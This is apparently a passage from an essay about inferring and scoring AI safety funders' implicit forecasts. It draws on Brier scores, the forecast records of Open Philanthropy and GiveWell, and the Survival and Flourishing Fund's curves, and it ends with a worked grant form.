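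Strategic answers are harder to detect. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to guide funders, so a respondent had an incentive to claim that another $10 million would transform her own area. Anonymity protected her from embarrassment but didn't remove that incentive, and it prevented O'Brien and colleagues from checking whether people favoured their own work. The scores for theoretical foundations and provable safety are some evidence against widespread exaggeration. Respondents who chose to rate that category scored its six areas low enough to put them all in the bottom half of the ranking, which is not what we would expect if they were trying to attract money to theory. Some may have been critics of theory, however, since choosing a category didn't mean that a respondent worked in it.

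Politeness probably distorts public statements more than anonymous ones. AE Studio's respondents were more hopeful about progress, and less inclined to expect AGI soon, than they thought their colleagues would be, possibly because people express different views in public from those they hold. If so, asking people privately would reveal something that neither their public statements nor their career choices do.

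Funders' statements raise the same suspicion. Coefficient Giving said it was so short of grantmakers that hiring one fewer could leave millions of dollars unspent for a year. Yet Alexander could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's standards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to such groups. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is too hard to do well, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm. He couldn't find a set of beliefs that explained both funders' behaviour.

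A difference in funding bars would be enough to explain this. Suppose that METR would do two dollars' worth of good with another dollar, and that Coefficient Giving funds only work that does at least three dollars' worth of good per dollar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would then do good by supporting METR, while Coefficient Giving would leave METR short of money and still want more staff to find better opportunities. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has given its bar as one possible reason for gaps like this. If Alexander's inference was wrong, the mistake was to assume that work worth funding is worth funding before anything else, and he could not have detected that mistake from the grants alone.

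Choices can still be evidence against what people say. Suppose a researcher says that she values success in agendas A and B equally, and that she would add 0.1 percentage points to A's chance of success by joining it, or 0.02 to B's. Given those figures, she should join A. If she joins B, either her figures are wrong or she wants something besides results. Joining A would fit what she said but wouldn't confirm the size of either figure.

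## Can an inferred forecast be scored, and what records would help?

A funder who never stated a forecast can still turn out to be right or wrong, so an observer might infer one from her grants and compare it with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

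### Scoring a range

Suppose a funder's choice implies only that she gave an agenda between a 5% and a 60% chance of success.

| Outcome | Score if she believed 5% | Score if she believed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda fails | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| The agenda succeeds | 0.9025 | 0.16 |

Whether the agenda fails or succeeds, her score could be above or below 0.25, which is what someone would score by saying 50% every time. The observer therefore can't tell whether she did better than that.

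More choices of the same kind don't help. If she backs six agendas, each with the same range, and one succeeds, her average score could be anything from 0.029 to 0.450. Beating 0.25 wouldn't show much skill here either, because a person who knew only that about one agenda in six succeeds, and gave each that chance, would score 0.139.

The score also depends on how well the observer inferred the forecast. If an event's true chance is t, a forecast of p scores t(1 − t) + (p − t)² on average. Suppose a funder correctly gives each agenda in a group a 10% chance, but an observer infers that she gave each 30%. Her own forecasts would score 0.09 on average, and the inferred ones 0.13. The inferred forecasts would look overconfident, and the observer couldn't tell from the results alone whether the funder had misjudged the agendas or the observer had misjudged her forecasts.

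### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight makes this worse, because an observer who knows the outcome can pick the belief that fits it. An admirer of the funder with six agendas could say that she must have given the one that succeeded a 60% chance and the other five 5% each, which gives the score of 0.029. A critic could reverse the figures for the same six grants and get 0.450. The admirer could even excuse almost any failure by citing Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail.

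An observer can avoid this by fixing a rule before the results arrive, such as always taking the middle of the range. That gives 32.5% for each agenda and an average score of 0.164. But the funder would get the same score whatever she believed within the range, so the score reflects the observer's rule more than the funder's judgement.

Asking the funder afterwards is not much better, since she also knows what happened. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, a judge who valued projects after they had finished wrote that he had only a "fuzzy recall" of what he first thought of their applications. He remembered that OPTIC, one of the three projects he credited with almost all of the value, had looked very promising. He had also bid to invest in it, which is better evidence than his memory because he bid before he knew the result.

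### What Open Philanthropy predicted

A forecast written down at the time of the decision gives one probability instead of a range, and hindsight can't influence it. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* says that the funder began experimenting with such forecasts in early 2016, to "pull out the implicit predictions" behind its decisions. Staff who recommend a grant can fill in an optional section of the internal writeup with an event, a deadline and a probability. Later they mark the prediction true or false.

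*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses Open Philanthropy's grant predictions, which seem to be the largest scored set that any funder has made public. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. They had scored 743, marking 382 true and 361 false. The mean Brier score was 0.217 and the median was 0.160. Since about half of the events happened, 0.25 is a reasonable benchmark, and the mean is somewhat better. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

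The modest score reflects weak resolution more than poor calibration. Resolution is a forecaster's ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. Someone who says 50% for everything, when half of the events happen, has perfect calibration and no resolution. The two combine as follows, where b is the share of events that happened:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

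Prieto puts resolution at 0.037, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. With b at 0.514, the last term is 0.250, so miscalibration was only about 0.004. A forecaster would get roughly the same resolution by sorting events into two equal piles, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did. Prieto relays one explanation, that staff make most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Reflection alone can improve calibration, but telling one case from another takes research.

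Calibration was worst at the highest confidence levels. Staff made only eight predictions with more than 90% confidence, and slightly more than half came true, presumably five. If the predictions were independent and each had a 90% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 4% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of overconfidence, but eight predictions is a very small sample for estimating how overconfident staff were.

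### Did any of it test an agenda?

None of Prieto's seven examples is a forecast of whether a line of research will reach its goal. One is that a grantee will hire analysts and other support staff within three months, and another is that it will have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK. Others concern vaccine trials, commitments to cage-free eggs and the number of advocates a project will find. One gives an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. The closest to a test of research quality is a forecast of somebody's opinion, a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the grantee's work "very good" after two years.

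Even accurate predictions about hiring are weak evidence about an agenda. Suppose a grantmaker thinks that a team has a 90% chance of making two hires if its approach is sound, and 85% if it isn't. She would forecast the hires at 86% if she gave the approach a 20% chance of being sound, and at 89% if she gave it 80%. Few people state probabilities precisely enough for a reader to notice the difference. Grant renewals are also weak evidence, since Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI while Open Philanthropy's advisors remained on balance sceptical of the research.

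The deadlines are also short for this purpose. About half of the predictions were due within two years, and only 13% were due in four years or more. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as the others, possibly because staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard to predict. Whether an alignment agenda will succeed is the kind of question they might have avoided.

Prieto lists several possible biases. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and might have chosen easy events or interpreted ambiguous results generously. Staff had also left 487 predictions unscored after their deadlines, many of them attached to grants that might be renewed. If those predictions averaged a score of 0.25, the overall mean would rise to about 0.230. Prieto also formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data.

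No later review seems to be public. Open Philanthropy's page on internal forecasts still refers readers to the one from June 2022.

### GiveWell's experience

GiveWell, which recommends grants mostly in global health, also records forecasts. Its *Internal forecasts* (2017) describes the aim as recording "the implicit predictions that inform our decisions" and checking them later. This assumes that the predictions already exist in some form, but a grantmaker may form one only when asked to write it down. A written forecast therefore doesn't prove that the prediction influenced the grant.

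GiveWell has published its forecasts on its grant pages since 2021. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), staff made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 of those had known outcomes when GiveWell reviewed them. Unlikely events happened somewhat more often than staff predicted, and likely ones somewhat less often. For example, 25% of the events they considered 10–20% likely happened, compared with an average forecast of 17%.

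Some forecasts could not be scored on time. In January 2022 GiveWell funded a programme that provides chlorine dispensers for drinking water, and gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least six to eight times that of giving people cash. In April 2023 it didn't yet have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell found that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Water treatment outcomes can be measured within a few years, so alignment funders should expect longer delays.

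The dispenser forecast comes closer than a hiring target to testing the reason for a grant, because it concerns how much good the money does. GiveWell also does "lookbacks", which compare a grant's actual results with what staff expected. A speaker in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) called systematic reviews of this kind "extremely rare" among funders.

### Records that would narrow the range

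The most direct record is a success probability with a resolution rule that defines what counts as success, by what date, and who decides. It gives the observer p and a way to score it. Writing down a number is easy, but writing a good rule takes much more work, and it may be a decade before the forecast can be scored. Better forecasts also cost more money. In March 2025 GiveWell paid a forecasting company $72,000 for one set of predictions about US foreign aid. At that price, commissioning a set for each of 200 technical safety grants would cost $14.4 million, about 9% of what Coefficient Giving spent on such grants in 2025.

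With a separate estimate of the marginal effect, Δp, an observer would no longer have to guess how crowded or tractable the funder thought the agenda was. The estimate needs two probabilities of success, one with the grant and one without. Only one of the two situations will happen, so nobody can check the difference for a single grant. Averaging over many grants would hardly help. To confirm that grants raise the chance of success from 2% to 2.3%, a funder would need results from nearly 9,000 comparable grants, even if it knew the 2% baseline exactly.

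A ranking takes less effort to give, perhaps only a few minutes. A funder could ask a researcher to rank several agendas by promise, assuming that she was equally good at all of them and that they were equally tractable, had the same number of people, and would be worth the same if they succeeded. This removes the factors that make her actual job poor evidence of her forecasts. People may also be better at ranking than at giving numbers. The judge who wrote *Austin's Scores* trusted his ranking more than his dollar values, which he thought could be wrong by a factor of two. But a ranking leaves out the probabilities, so a researcher who gives two agendas chances of 40% and 10% will rank them in the same order as one who gives them 2% and 1%.

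The Long-Term Future Fund's examples showed that near-misses put limits on how much a funder valued a project, but not on p. Publishing them can embarrass applicants, and disguising them takes work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports what organisations would have received from a larger budget, but only when the extra amount is at least $100,000 or 10% of the organisation's base request.

### Recording a whole curve

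The Survival and Flourishing Fund already gets much richer records from its S-process, which collects recommenders' curves. Suppose a recommender thinks the first money given to an interpretability team does 8 units of good per $1,000, and that this rate falls steadily to zero at $400,000. The first $100,000 would then do 700 units of good, and the next $100,000 would do 500. If she also recorded that the agenda's success would be worth 100,000 units (V), and valued the funding only for making that success more likely, an observer could infer that she expected the two sums to raise its probability by 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points (Δp). If she recorded the probability itself (p) as well, the observer would have a forecast that could be scored.

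The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the resulting amounts but not the curves, and the amounts can hide what individual recommenders thought. In 2025 the software also averaged everyone's curves to create a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which accounted for $676,000 (74%) of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI. The three groups of real recommenders accounted for the rest. Perhaps many recommenders liked FAR AI moderately and few put it first, but the published totals can't confirm that.

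Recommenders also adjust their curves as they talk to one another during the round. This may well improve the grants, but it means the final curves are no longer independent opinions. Keeping each person's first draft would take almost no extra work and would show how much the discussion changed their curve.

It is hard to build up a long record for any one person, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders each round and often alters the process. One exception is Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has taken part four times, but he warns against reading too much into his judgements. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) said he had worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't investigate every promising application seriously, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics. A curve with a precise value at every dollar could therefore come from a quick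 impression.

A new platform, Lightcone Commons, is extending the method to other donors. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes participants stating their curves and then taking turns to fund whatever they value most among the remaining opportunities. Mowshowitz admits that people could game this a little, but thinks others would notice. Funders can see evaluators' records to learn whose recommendations to trust, but outsiders trying to infer beliefs don't get the same access. Fees come to 5% of the grants, including 2% for evaluators, or up to $1 million on a $20 million round.

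| Record | What an observer no longer has to guess | What the observer still can't tell | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability with a resolution rule | p | Δp and V | Defining success, then waiting years |
| Chances with and without the grant | Δp, and p if the rule is clear | V, and whether Δp was accurate | Careful thought about a difference nobody can check |
| Ranking under equal conditions | The effects of skill and crowding | How far apart the agendas are | A few minutes per person |
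| Near-misses | The limits on a project's value to the funder | p, and how Δp and V contribute | Applicants' privacy |
| Value of each added dollar | How expected benefit changes with the amount | p, and how Δp and V contribute | Evaluators' time, over a round of six to eight months |

### A form for one grant

A funder could put the most useful of these records on one page. The form below is for an invented $300,000 grant to two researchers building an interpretability tool. The funder will pay at most $100 million for each percentage point of catastrophic risk that a grant removes.

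| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would count as success? | By the end of 2030, the tool finds the hidden goal in at least 8 of 10 test models, and wrongly reports one in at most 1 of 10 ordinary models |
| Who decides? | Two researchers whom the funder doesn't support |
| Chance that the approach is sound | 20% |
| Chance of success with the grant (p) | 12% |
| Chance of success without it | 11.5% |
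| Value of success (V) | 1 percentage point less risk of an AI catastrophe |
| Most the funder would pay for the research alone | $500,000 |
| Other reasons for the grant | It would train two new researchers, but the funder would make it anyway |
| Rank among agendas, other things being equal | Second, after AI control and ahead of agent foundations |
| Early test | By the end of 2027, the tool finds a hidden goal in one test model: 30% (70% if the approach is sound, 20% if it isn't) |

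A reader can check that these answers agree. The grant raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, which at the stated V removes 0.005 points of risk. At $100 million a point, that is worth $500,000, the amount given on the form. The forecast for the early test also follows from the other figures, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30.

The early test lets the funder score a forecast after about a year. Unlike a hiring target, it also provides evidence about the agenda. A pass would raise the chance that the approach is sound from 20% to about 47%, and a failure would lower it to about 9%. If the tool then missed its 2030 goal, the 12% forecast would score 0.0144. An observer working from the grant alone might have been able to narrow the score only to between 0.0025 and 0.36. One score would still be very weak evidence of the funder's skill, so she would need to fill in the same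 form for many grants, including some she rejected.

A team might not like reading that its main supporter gives it a 12% chance, so a grantmaker who expects the team to read the form might write 30% instead. GiveWell's published forecasts suggest that some funders can tolerate this. Others could keep the form private until the end of 2030, as long as someone outside the organisation holds a dated copy.
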